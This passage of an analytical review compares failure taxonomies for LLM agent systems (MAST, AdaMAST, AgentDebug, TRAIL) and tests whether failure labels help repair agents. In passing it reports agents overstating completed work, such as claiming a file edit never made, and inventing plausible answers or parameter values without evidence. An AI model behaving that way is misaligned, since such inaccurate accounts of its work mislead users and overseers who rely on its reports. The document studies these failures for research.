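Potts and Sudhof chose the version with the report alone because they wanted to study broad patterns, not individual conversations. This reasoning holds reasonably well for random errors, which largely cancel out over 100,000 conversations, but not for an error that the models share, which pushes the total in the same direction each time. They also argue that their annotators could recognise the failures because they were much more capable than the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 that produced the conversations. They acknowledge that a developer who monitors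 the newest models doesn't have that advantage.

Annotators who work independently can also agree on a label that a later reviewer rejects. In 210 of Luan and colleagues' 536 runs, the three annotators chose the same categories, main category and step. The fourth annotator changed 23 of these decisions, or 11%. In another 77 runs, the final combination matched none of the three annotators' proposals. The fourth annotator could also have been wrong, and another opinion wouldn't settle the matter. Researchers can be more certain of the right label when they plant the fault themselves, as Bi and colleagues did for AgentErrata, but they can only plant faults they have already thought of.

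## Where the schemes disagree about the same failure

Agreement figures describe annotators who share one codebook. Annotators who use different schemes can each apply their definitions correctly and still label the same failure differently. Published counts may therefore differ because of differences in the labels, the agents or both.

### A failed login under six schemes

Cemri and colleagues published an example from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. They built a system in which each app has its own agent, which can read that app's documentation. A supervisor agent holds the user's task and personal details, including login credentials. The app agents are instructed to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they need it.

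In this trace, the phone agent doesn't tell the supervisor the required username format, and the supervisor doesn't ask. The logins keep failing, and the task fails too. Cemri and colleagues label the exchange "information withholding".

The table adds labels from five other schemes. A label marked "inferred" comes from applying a scheme's definitions to the published description of the trace. The schemes' creators have not confirmed the inferred labels.

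| Scheme | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Inter-agent misalignment: information withholding | Published |
| Modules (AgentErrorTaxonomy) | Planning: constraint ignorance | Inferred |
| Tool calls (ToolScan) | Wrong argument value | Inferred |
| Source-aware taxonomy | Agentic source, execution stage, interaction capability | Inferred |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | No matching category | Inferred |
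| Reason's classes | Lapse or mistake | Inferred |

The MAST label describes a message the phone agent never sent, while the tool-call label describes the login that failed as a result. Both are accurate, but they suggest different repairs. A developer could require app agents to pass on the format of every value they request, or make the login tool state the required format whenever it rejects a username.

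The module label fits less well because *AgentDebug* has no module for communication. "Constraint ignorance" is right if the phone agent read the requirement but left it out of its request. If the agent read the requirement and then lost track of it, the failure is a memory error. If it never opened the documentation, neither label fits well.

Under the source-aware taxonomy, the label depends on whether the annotator can find where the defect entered. It entered in the exchange between the agents, so the label should be interaction. An annotator who couldn't trace it that far would label the rejected login instead, probably as actuation.

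None of Microsoft's 27 categories covers an agent that innocently leaves something out. Reason's scheme does. It classifies the phone agent's omission as a lapse if the agent planned to mention the format but forgot, or as a mistake if the agent wrongly assumed that the supervisor knew it.

The closest match to MAST's label is "poor information sharing", a type in Pitre and colleagues' study of debates. They found it in only 29 failed debates, perhaps because every agent in a debate can read the whole question.

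### Six failures and where each scheme puts them

Three more schemes draw the boundaries differently. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) groups fifteen modes under reasoning, input and context, and system operation, and reuses several of MAST's names. Vinay works at Microsoft, but this scheme is separate from the company's own taxonomy. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) sorts 104 failures from 204 runs by whether they arose in planning, execution or the final response. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has six categories, all for planning errors.

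Some pairings in the table are approximate, especially for late stops and missed questions, because the definitions don't match exactly.

| Failure | MAST | Bi and colleagues | Other placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated requirement | System design | Reasoning | Reasoning (Vinay); planning (*Agent Planning Benchmark*) |
| Repeating steps | System design | Control flow | Reasoning (Vinay); planning (*Exploring Autonomous Agents*) |
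| Stopping too late | System design | Control flow | Reasoning, as looping (Vinay) |
| Stopping too early | Task verification | Control flow | Planning (*Agent Planning Benchmark*) |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | Inter-agent misalignment | Action | Action (*AgentDebug*) |
| Not asking for missing information | Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning | Input and context (Vinay) |

### Specification: unclear instructions or disobedience

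When an agent breaks a requirement, the fault may lie in the instructions or in how the agent followed them. Cemri and colleagues use one label for this failure, whether it comes from the design of the system, a poor prompt from the user, or the limits of the model.

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" gives the example of ChatDev, which was asked to write a Wordle game with a daily five-letter word. ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words, and did the same again after it was explicitly told not to use one. The paper concludes that the system was badly designed for interpreting specifications, but a model that tends to ignore explicit rules would have produced the same result.

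Vinay places disobedience under reasoning, the division for errors that arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. But Vinay also writes that conflicts between instructions and context often trigger disobedience, and lists conflicting instructions as a separate failure mode under the input and context division. An annotator would have to decide whether the instructions were clear before choosing a division.

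The schemes also classify a missed clarification question differently. In MAST's example, the user wants to give five stars to all the songs in some Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asks the supervisor for an access token, but the supervisor looks up the account passwords instead, and the system uses a password as the token. MAST classifies this as a failure between agents, while a list of tool-call errors would classify it as a wrong value in a call.

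Vinay attributes such failures to ambiguous or incomplete prompts and argues that people often misdiagnose them as bad reasoning. This explanation fits an agent that guesses what a vague user meant better than it fits the Spotify run, where the agent had specified exactly what it needed.

Albayaydh and colleagues discuss the same behaviour under tool invocation. They cite NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear user requests, on which models tended to invent plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking the user. Placing the failure there helps a developer who can make a tool reject invented values, but it helps little when the invented value is valid.

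### Execution: planning errors and repeated attempts

The phone agent's repeated logins are a planning failure under one scheme and an execution failure under another. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* counts endless repetition of a failed subtask as a planning failure, because the model hasn't learned from its errors and keeps issuing the same subtask. Li and colleagues would classify a repeated failed attempt as a failure of execution and of the agent's ability to regulate itself. A developer might reasonably limit retries in either case.

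MAST's "step repetition" doesn't strictly apply to these logins, because its definition covers steps the agents have already completed, and a failed login isn't complete. Many annotators would probably use the label anyway.

Schemes differ even on simple errors in a call. *MemGen* (2025), which proposes a memory system for agents, classes a missing required argument as a parsing error, together with malformed calls. ToolScan counts the same omission as a wrong value, so the two papers' rates of parsing errors cover different sets of calls.

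### Coordination: from under 3% to all of the failures

MAST classifies reasoning-action mismatch as inter-agent misalignment, although *MemGen* defines the same error for a single agent. This mode accounts for 13.2% of all MAST's labels. Without it, inter-agent misalignment would drop from 32.3% of the labels to about 19%, and from the second largest of MAST's three categories to the smallest.

The placement makes more sense in Cemri and colleagues' example. HyperAgent, a system for software repair, was working on a bug in Pylint. Its Navigator agent found a fix but told the Planner agent only the location of the relevant code. The "action" here is a message, so the mismatch did affect another agent.

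However, this example is hard to distinguish from information withholding. In another HyperAgent run, on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the Navigator again produced a possible solution and didn't pass it on. Cemri and colleagues present that run as an example of information withholding and of disobeying a role. In a third run, the Navigator also didn't pass on a proposed solution, but they use that run to illustrate step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying a role.

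These examples may not list every label that applied to each run, but they still leave a new annotator unsure what to call an agent that does not share its solution. The same uncertainty could affect MAST-Data, because Cemri and colleagues refer to these examples when they describe the prompt for their LLM annotator.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define coordination much more broadly. They count ambiguous specifications, misalignment between agents and gaps in verification as coordination defects, which covers all three of MAST's categories. Depending on the definition, coordination could therefore account for all of MAST's labels, 32%, 19% or, if only withheld and ignored information count, less than 3%.

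### Verification: early stops and uncaught mistakes

MAST splits bad stopping decisions between two categories. It classes failing to recognise when to stop as a system design issue (12.4% of labels) and stopping too early as a verification failure (6.2%). The split is defensible because stopping late mostly wastes effort, while stopping early can cut off the final check.

The evidence from MAST-Data favours grouping stopping too early with stopping too late, as Bi and colleagues do. Cemri and colleagues suggest that AppWorld's agents often stop too early because the system has no predefined workflow, which makes the conditions for stopping less obvious. That would explain equally well why agents stop too late.

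A comparison of two frameworks supports the same conclusion. Each framework used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for 100 runs on the same set of programming tasks. The LLM annotator assigned the labels.

| Failure mode | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 |

Changing the framework replaced late stops with early ones. In MAST's totals, this appears as fewer design issues and more verification failures, even though the change was in the design. The pattern did not hold with CodeLlama, a weaker model. With that model, both frameworks often stopped too late, and premature termination was about equally common in each (25 and 26 runs).

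Verification labels can also hide ordinary mistakes. In one AG2 run, the problem gives eight quiz scores, mentions a forgotten ninth, and states that the mean is 70. The agent counts ten quizzes and answers 130 instead of 60. Cemri and colleagues label the run "no or incomplete verification". A scheme with a reasoning category would probably record the miscount.

MAST has no label for a simple miscount because Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that better design, coordination or checking might prevent. That focus is reasonable for people who design multi-agent systems. But almost any wrong answer that reaches the user has got past a check, so a high share of verification failures may partly reflect how often the model makes mistakes.

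Albayaydh and colleagues use "verification" in yet another way. They report that MAST's three categories map closely onto two of their own clusters, one for coordination between agents and one for the validity of benchmark measurements. Only MAST's verification failures seem a possible match for the second cluster, and the match is poor because an agent failing to check its answer is a different problem from a benchmark scoring a good answer as wrong. Albayaydh and colleagues treat the overlap between independent schemes as evidence for their taxonomy, but similar names can make that overlap look greater than it is.

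### How much of one scheme fits into another

Li and colleagues compared their 65 failure types with MAST's fourteen modes and found that 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the literature records they had collected belong to types without a MAST counterpart. They also inspected 50 randomly chosen episodes one by one and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%).

The comparison of types had found no MAST label for 33 of those 50 episodes. The two methods agreed on only 36 episodes, with both finding no label for 29 and both finding one for seven. They disagreed on the other 14, which gives a κ of about 0.32. MAST evidently leaves out many of these failures, but the exact share depends heavily on the method of comparison.

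Much of the gap probably comes from scope. MAST describes what agents do in multi-agent systems. The GitHub collection also includes agents that work alone, and nearly half of its episodes have a source outside the agent. If the phone service in the AppWorld run had been down, the logins would have failed in much the same way, but no MAST mode describes an outage.

Li and colleagues, who did this mapping, created the rival scheme, and a more generous reading of MAST's broad modes might have covered more episodes. In the other direction, they could match every MAST mode with at least one of their own types. They acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination, and that their test concerns what each scheme can express, not which gives better diagnoses. They recommend that future studies apply both schemes to the same cases and compare the resulting repairs.

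A different team also found gaps in MAST. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help run and maintain industrial equipment, applied MAST to 881 runs. The automated method it used could also propose up to two new failure modes per run. The most common proposed modes were ineffective error recovery (160 cases), overstating what the agent had completed (122) and unclear or superfluous output (110).

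A method that encourages new categories is likely to produce some, so the counts alone don't show that they should be added to MAST. MAST may already cover overstated completion, since its example of premature termination is an agent that claimed to have edited a file in Flask, a web framework, when it hadn't. Ineffective recovery is a more convincing gap, because MAST has no exact label for an agent that keeps retrying a failed login.

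### Why failure shares do not compare across papers

Two papers that used the same categories could still report different percentages if they tested different tasks. With the same framework and model, *MASLab* found that format errors accounted for 22% of failures on graduate-level science questions and 57% on mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute 75% of GPT-4.1's failures on airline tasks to errors in processing output, following rules and following instructions, compared with 33% of its failures on customer-record tasks.

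A paper's account of why multi-agent systems fail also depends on which systems it studies. When Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev with GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification.

Papers also count different things, so their counts for the same run can differ and each be correct under its own rules. Suppose the phone agent tried the same wrong username five times. A tool-call scheme would count five wrong values. MAST would record information withholding once for the whole trace and could also record other modes. *AgentRx* would choose one critical step and give the run a single category.

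*AgentAtlas* (2026) proposes separate fields for the kind of mistake and its impact. The phone run might get "wrong argument" for the mistake and "wrong final state" for the impact, so a reader could at least avoid comparing one paper's mistakes with another's impacts.

The base of a percentage can also be unclear. *AssetOpsBench* analysed 881 runs but reports its 122 cases of overstated completion as 23.8%, which implies a total of about 513. That total is probably the number of newly proposed labels, so the percentage doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of runs had this failure.

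*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts errors in individual passages of a trace. It found errors in 36.9% of successful runs, which a study of only failed runs would miss. It also warns that raw counts depend on how often each stage of work occurs. An agent that searches 40 times and plans once has many more chances to make a search error. Gaps in the evidence were the most common type of error, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with several of the rarer types.

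The source of the records can matter even more. Li and colleagues applied one codebook to both research papers and GitHub, so different definitions can't explain the contrast in the table.

| Failure type | Literature | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Planning failure | 32 (8.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| Misinterpreted perception | 34 (8.6%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Tool misuse | 11 (2.8%) | 178 (14.9%) |
| External tool failure | 11 (2.8%) | 315 (26.3%) |

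Planning failures are about three times as common as external tool failures in the research papers, but on GitHub, external tool failures outnumber planning failures by 39 to one. Someone who read only the papers would try to improve planning before the connections to outside services, and someone who read only GitHub would do the reverse.

Part of the contrast is probably due to differences in what gets reported. An outage produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a bug report, while a bad plan may lead to a plausible answer that nobody questions. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that 75% of the failures it observed gave no explicit error and were noticed only when someone inspected the output. The search for GitHub records may have added to the contrast, because its terms included "timeout" and "crash", which are more likely to find technical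 faults than poor plans.

Li and colleagues place 77.3% of the GitHub episodes in the execution stage, compared with 30.7% of the literature records. This gap of 46.6 percentage points stayed between 43 and 47 when they gave projects different weights, left out the ten largest or merged repeated reports. But these checks reuse the same public sources, so they can't show whether programmers encounter few planning failures or don't report them. To find out, researchers would need to label a random sample of a deployed agent's runs, including those that nobody complained about.

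## Fixed or system-specific categories, and whether labels help repair agents

Anyone labeling such a sample must first choose a list of categories. A fixed list such as MAST lets different teams look for the same failures, and a new team can learn from the difficulties others had applying it, such as deciding when repetition counts as a failure. But a fixed list can't anticipate the failures specific to a system that hasn't been built yet. If an invoice agent gets a separate checking agent, its most useful category might be "the checker approves totals without reopening the invoices", which no general list contains. An annotator using MAST would record incorrect verification, which is accurate but doesn't identify the prompt that needs to change.

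Some designers have gradually extended a fixed list, as IBM did with its defect types. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) derive the whole list from one system's traces. Their method, AdaMAST, comes from the group that created MAST.

### How AdaMAST derives categories

AdaMAST fixes only three broad divisions, which sort failures by where a developer would intervene.

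| Division | Intervention | Example of a derived category |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | Repair the scaffold or the way it coordinates agents | A run ends before the task is complete |
| Role-specific | Change the role of one agent | A coordinator combines answers that conflict |
| Domain-specific | Supply knowledge about the task | A derivation with consistent numbers breaks a law of physics |

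Language models do nearly all the work within these divisions:

1. A model reads a sample of traces and describes the domain, its terms and its common errors.
2. A program extracts the agents' names, and the model infers each agent's role from its behaviour. Another program flags patterns such as loops, refusals and cut-off output.
3. The model proposes categories for each division in two passes. It may start from general ideas about likely system and domain failures, but it keeps a category only if the traces support it. Role categories come from the traces alone.
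4. The model removes duplicates, checks that each category is in the right division, and looks for overlaps and gaps.

Across 203 derivations, the median number of categories fell from 24 proposed to 20. A team of agents for competitive programming received 25 categories, 13 of them role-specific. A simpler system for mathematics had no distinct roles and received no role-specific categories.

The draft list must then pass an acceptance test. Four models label five traces that were not used to derive the list. Each model first looks for errors independently, and an error counts if at least two models find it. The models then assign each counted error to a division and a category, and may discuss disagreements over categories for two rounds. The list passes if the average κ across the six pairs of models is at least 0.75 and coverage, presumably the share of failures that fit a category, is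 at least 0.70. If it fails, the method merges, adds or relabels categories and tests the list again, for up to five rounds.

This test is easier to pass than it looks from the κ, which measures agreement only on broad failure areas, so two models that choose different categories in the same area count as agreeing. The models also share a growing collection of decision rules and examples and, like MAST's annotators, stop once agreement is high enough. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't show that the categories are correct.

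AdaMAST can also revise a system's list of categories after deployment, which makes comparisons less reliable even within one system. Its list for a system that solves olympiad mathematics began with 36 categories and ended with 16. If the number of failures in a category falls over that period, the system may have improved, or the definitions may have changed.

### Comparison with existing lists

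The category lists that AdaMAST derived for six domains had little in common. Any two lists overlapped by 0.14 on average, measured as the number of categories they share divided by the number of distinct categories across both. For example, two lists of 20 categories that share five would score 5/35, or about 0.14. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues argue that if a fixed list were enough, AdaMAST would keep producing it.

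The overlap is low partly because the method always requires domain-specific categories. When the researchers reduced each list to broad failures such as loops and format errors, the overlap rose to 0.50. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two lists derived separately from the same system. If that were also low, much of the variation would come from differences in the model's wording.

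Four models labelled *TRAIL*'s GAIA traces, which experts had already labelled. They did so twice with the same prompts, once using *TRAIL*'s own categories and once using 29 categories that AdaMAST had derived without seeing the experts' labels. Agreement with the experts was higher with AdaMAST's categories (κ of 0.68 against 0.52), and discussion and a requirement to cite evidence raised it to 0.73.

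These figures again cover only broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures). On *TRAIL*'s 20 individual categories, κ was about 0.34. The κ of 0.68 also depends on counting an area as present if any of the four models reported it. When at least two had to report it, κ fell to 0.50.

A model matched 28 of the 29 derived categories to a clear counterpart in *TRAIL*. The fixed list therefore missed little here, although its categories were often broader. For example, "incorrect problem identification" covers both misusing a table filter and confusing two entities, which a developer might fix in different ways.

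### Choosing between attempts

If an agent makes several attempts at a task, labels might help pick the one that succeeded. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five recorded attempts at each of up to 89 tasks. They turned each category into either a question for a model or a simple check, such as a count of retries. A selector then learned from the other tasks which of these signals best predicted success. The table gives the share of tasks solved under three scaffolds.

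| Method | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
| A general model-based verifier | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Selector with MAST's list | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Selector with AdaMAST's list | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Perfect choice | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

The selector clearly helps, but AdaMAST's lead over MAST is only about four, three and one tasks, and fitting the categories to the system explains little of it. With a list derived from olympiad mathematics, Terminus 2 solved 74.2% of tasks and Claude Code solved 72.4%, at least as many as with the list made for Terminal-Bench. Cutting the Terminal-Bench list from 44 categories to five made no difference with Terminus 2. The selector apparently relies mostly on general signs of trouble, such as the number of errors.

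### Guiding agents while they work

A list of failures could matter more when the agent reads it directly. In another experiment, coding agents working on the 50 issues in SWE-bench Verified Mini paused at set points, checked their recent work for the listed failures, and repaired any they found before continuing.

| What the agent received | SWE-agent with GPT-5, one run | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, average of three runs |
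|---|---|---|
| No added feedback | 50% | 64.0% |
| A prompt to reflect in its own words | 60% | Not tested |
| MAST's list | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST's list | 70% | 70.7% |

With SWE-agent, half of the total gain came from prompting the agent to reflect. The agent solved four more issues with MAST's list of categories than with free reflection, and five more with AdaMAST's. AdaMAST had an advantage over MAST because its SWE-agent categories came from runs on the same issues, and some may have contained hints about those bugs.

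Naming a failure did not reliably prevent it. A model labelled the failures after the runs. Without feedback, the most common failure was leaving unwanted material in the patch, which happened in 13 cases. With AdaMAST's list, it happened in none, but cases of relying on improvised checks instead of proper tests rose from 12 to 14. An agent can easily tidy a patch once it remembers to, but designing a good test takes more ability.

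The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels used OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions that require calculations from documents. Two groups used the same model, checkpoints and repair procedure, but only one received the 15 derived categories. That group answered 69 questions correctly, and the other answered 59. Twenty questions were answered correctly only with the labels, and ten only without them. If the labels had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. When the scorer accepted answers within 5% of the correct figure, the lead shrank from ten questions to one.

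### The label or the information around it

AdaMAST also supplied feedback to a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system and keeps the better versions. On 655 unseen olympiad problems, the final system scored 91.9% with AdaMAST's labels, 89.5% with MAST's and 87.9% with free-text reflection. This is the paper's largest test on unseen tasks, but each figure comes from a single search. The searches also differed in length. The free-text search ended after 26 rounds, while AdaMAST's ran to round 97 and made its last two gains at rounds 69 and 89. At round 26, AdaMAST's system solved only two more of the 20 problems used to guide the search than the free-text system did.

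Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues tested whether the labels themselves help by giving the search the same diagnosis in different forms. On TheoremQA, a set of mathematics problems, the average score over three searches was 56.7% with category labels, 61.1% with a prose summary and 56.7% with raw trace excerpts. These differences are within the variation between searches, so the researchers don't claim that labels work better than prose. They attribute AdaMAST's value to deriving a list of categories once and reusing it for several purposes.

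Their evidence that a short list can replace a large collection of traces is weaker than it first appears, because the model they tested did almost as well without the list. They asked a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to predict whether TheoremQA runs had succeeded. Its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 91.7% with a list derived from 40 runs, 82.5% with the 40 traces themselves, and 90.0% with neither. Making models go through the list category by category before answering lowered accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, because they found real faults in successful runs and wrongly predicted failure.

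### Repairs credited to a diagnosis

The MAST paper gives two examples of repairs guided by its categories, both in ChatDev with GPT-4o. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement, a failure in MAST's category of disobeying a role. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. They separately added a step that checked the program against the task's overall objective, and success on the ProgramDev tasks rose by 15.6%.

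Both figures are probably percentage points, since they exactly match three and five extra successes in 32 tasks. But Cemri and colleagues describe ProgramDev as having 30 tasks, and a single run on 30 tasks could change the rate only in steps of about 3.3 points. On either count, the gains are only a few tasks. The second change also gave the system more work per task, and extra checking might have helped regardless of the diagnosis. A developer who had read the traces without MAST could have made the same changes. Cemri and colleagues describe the effects of such simple fixes as inconsistent.

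*AgentDebug* tests diagnosis more directly, by giving agents feedback on the root cause and letting them try to recover. Compared with the strongest alternative, it was 17% more accurate at finding the step that caused the failure and 24% more accurate at getting the whole diagnosis right. The reported 26% gain in task success is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 63% or from 10% to 12.6%. Because the feedback combines a location, an explanation and a correction, we can't tell from the gain whether the module label helped. The gain supports the diagnosis as a whole only if the agents in the comparison had equal chances to try again.

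### Repair or a lucky rerun

An agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt without any diagnosis. Luan and colleagues measured this with the 536 failed web runs they had labelled. Their tool, SymTrace, records every model response and tool result. To replay a run, it returns the recorded results up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live, so a researcher can change one step while keeping the earlier steps the same.

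Each method in the table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at a setting meant to minimise randomness.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun with general critical advice | 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Restart at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
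| Restart at a suspicious step, with its symptoms and evidence | 1 | 20.1% |

Feedback on the final answer did no better than running the task again. Restarting at a suspicious step repaired almost three times as many failures as the full reruns and was the best method in all three frameworks.

However, this experiment doesn't show that the human labels identified the right step. After each step, the method used fixed rules to detect four kinds of symptom and a model to confirm or reject them. It intervened at the first step whose score passed a threshold. The agent then received the symptom categories and the supporting evidence, while agents that restarted at a random or final step received only a general instruction to check their work. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could come from the choice of step, the label, the evidence or a combination.

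The suspicious-step method also used more computation, with 1,328 recorded model calls against 1,021 for the full reruns, but it still repaired about twice as many failures per call. The count for the reruns seems too low. They left 499 failures unrepaired, and three attempts at each would make almost 1,500 attempts, far more than the recorded calls. Either many attempts ended before reaching the model or the log missed some calls. If many attempts did end early, the reruns' 6.9% repair rate understates what rerunning can achieve. The rerun prompts also asked only for the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from browsing.

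A successful rerun can also leave the original fault in place. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages they retrieved didn't contain the observations. Under two of the rerun methods, the agent reported that it couldn't determine the answer. In the unguided rerun, the agent answered 30% and said it had relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. Anyone who had proposed a diagnosis before that rerun could have counted the result as confirmation of the diagnosis.

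Successes were no more stable than failures. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A change may therefore seem to break an agent by chance, just as it may seem to fix one. A failed repair also doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong, because an agent can be told correctly what its error was and still be unable to avoid it.

### What a fair test needs

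A test of whether labels help would have to meet three conditions:

- **Equal compute:** Every group gets the same budget of model calls or tokens, including those spent on diagnosis. The group without a diagnosis can spend its whole budget on further attempts.
- **The same feedback without the label:** One group might read that the calculator call added dollars to euros, and another might read the same sentence plus the label "constraint ignorance". A third group could receive a wrong label, to check whether any label would have the same effect.
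- **Unseen tasks:** Researchers derive the categories and choose the repair instructions on one set of tasks and measure success on another. For a claim about agents in general, the second set should also include systems that supplied no traces.

The test would also need far more tasks than most of these experiments used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 tasks in each group. To detect a rise from 68% to 70%, the difference between MAST's and AdaMAST's lists with SWE-agent, they would need more than 8,000. Giving every group the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but probably not to 50.

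To test the diagnosis itself, researchers would also have to keep the run unchanged up to the repaired step, then check that the recorded fault was gone. In the Chicago example, they would check that the agent found the weather records.
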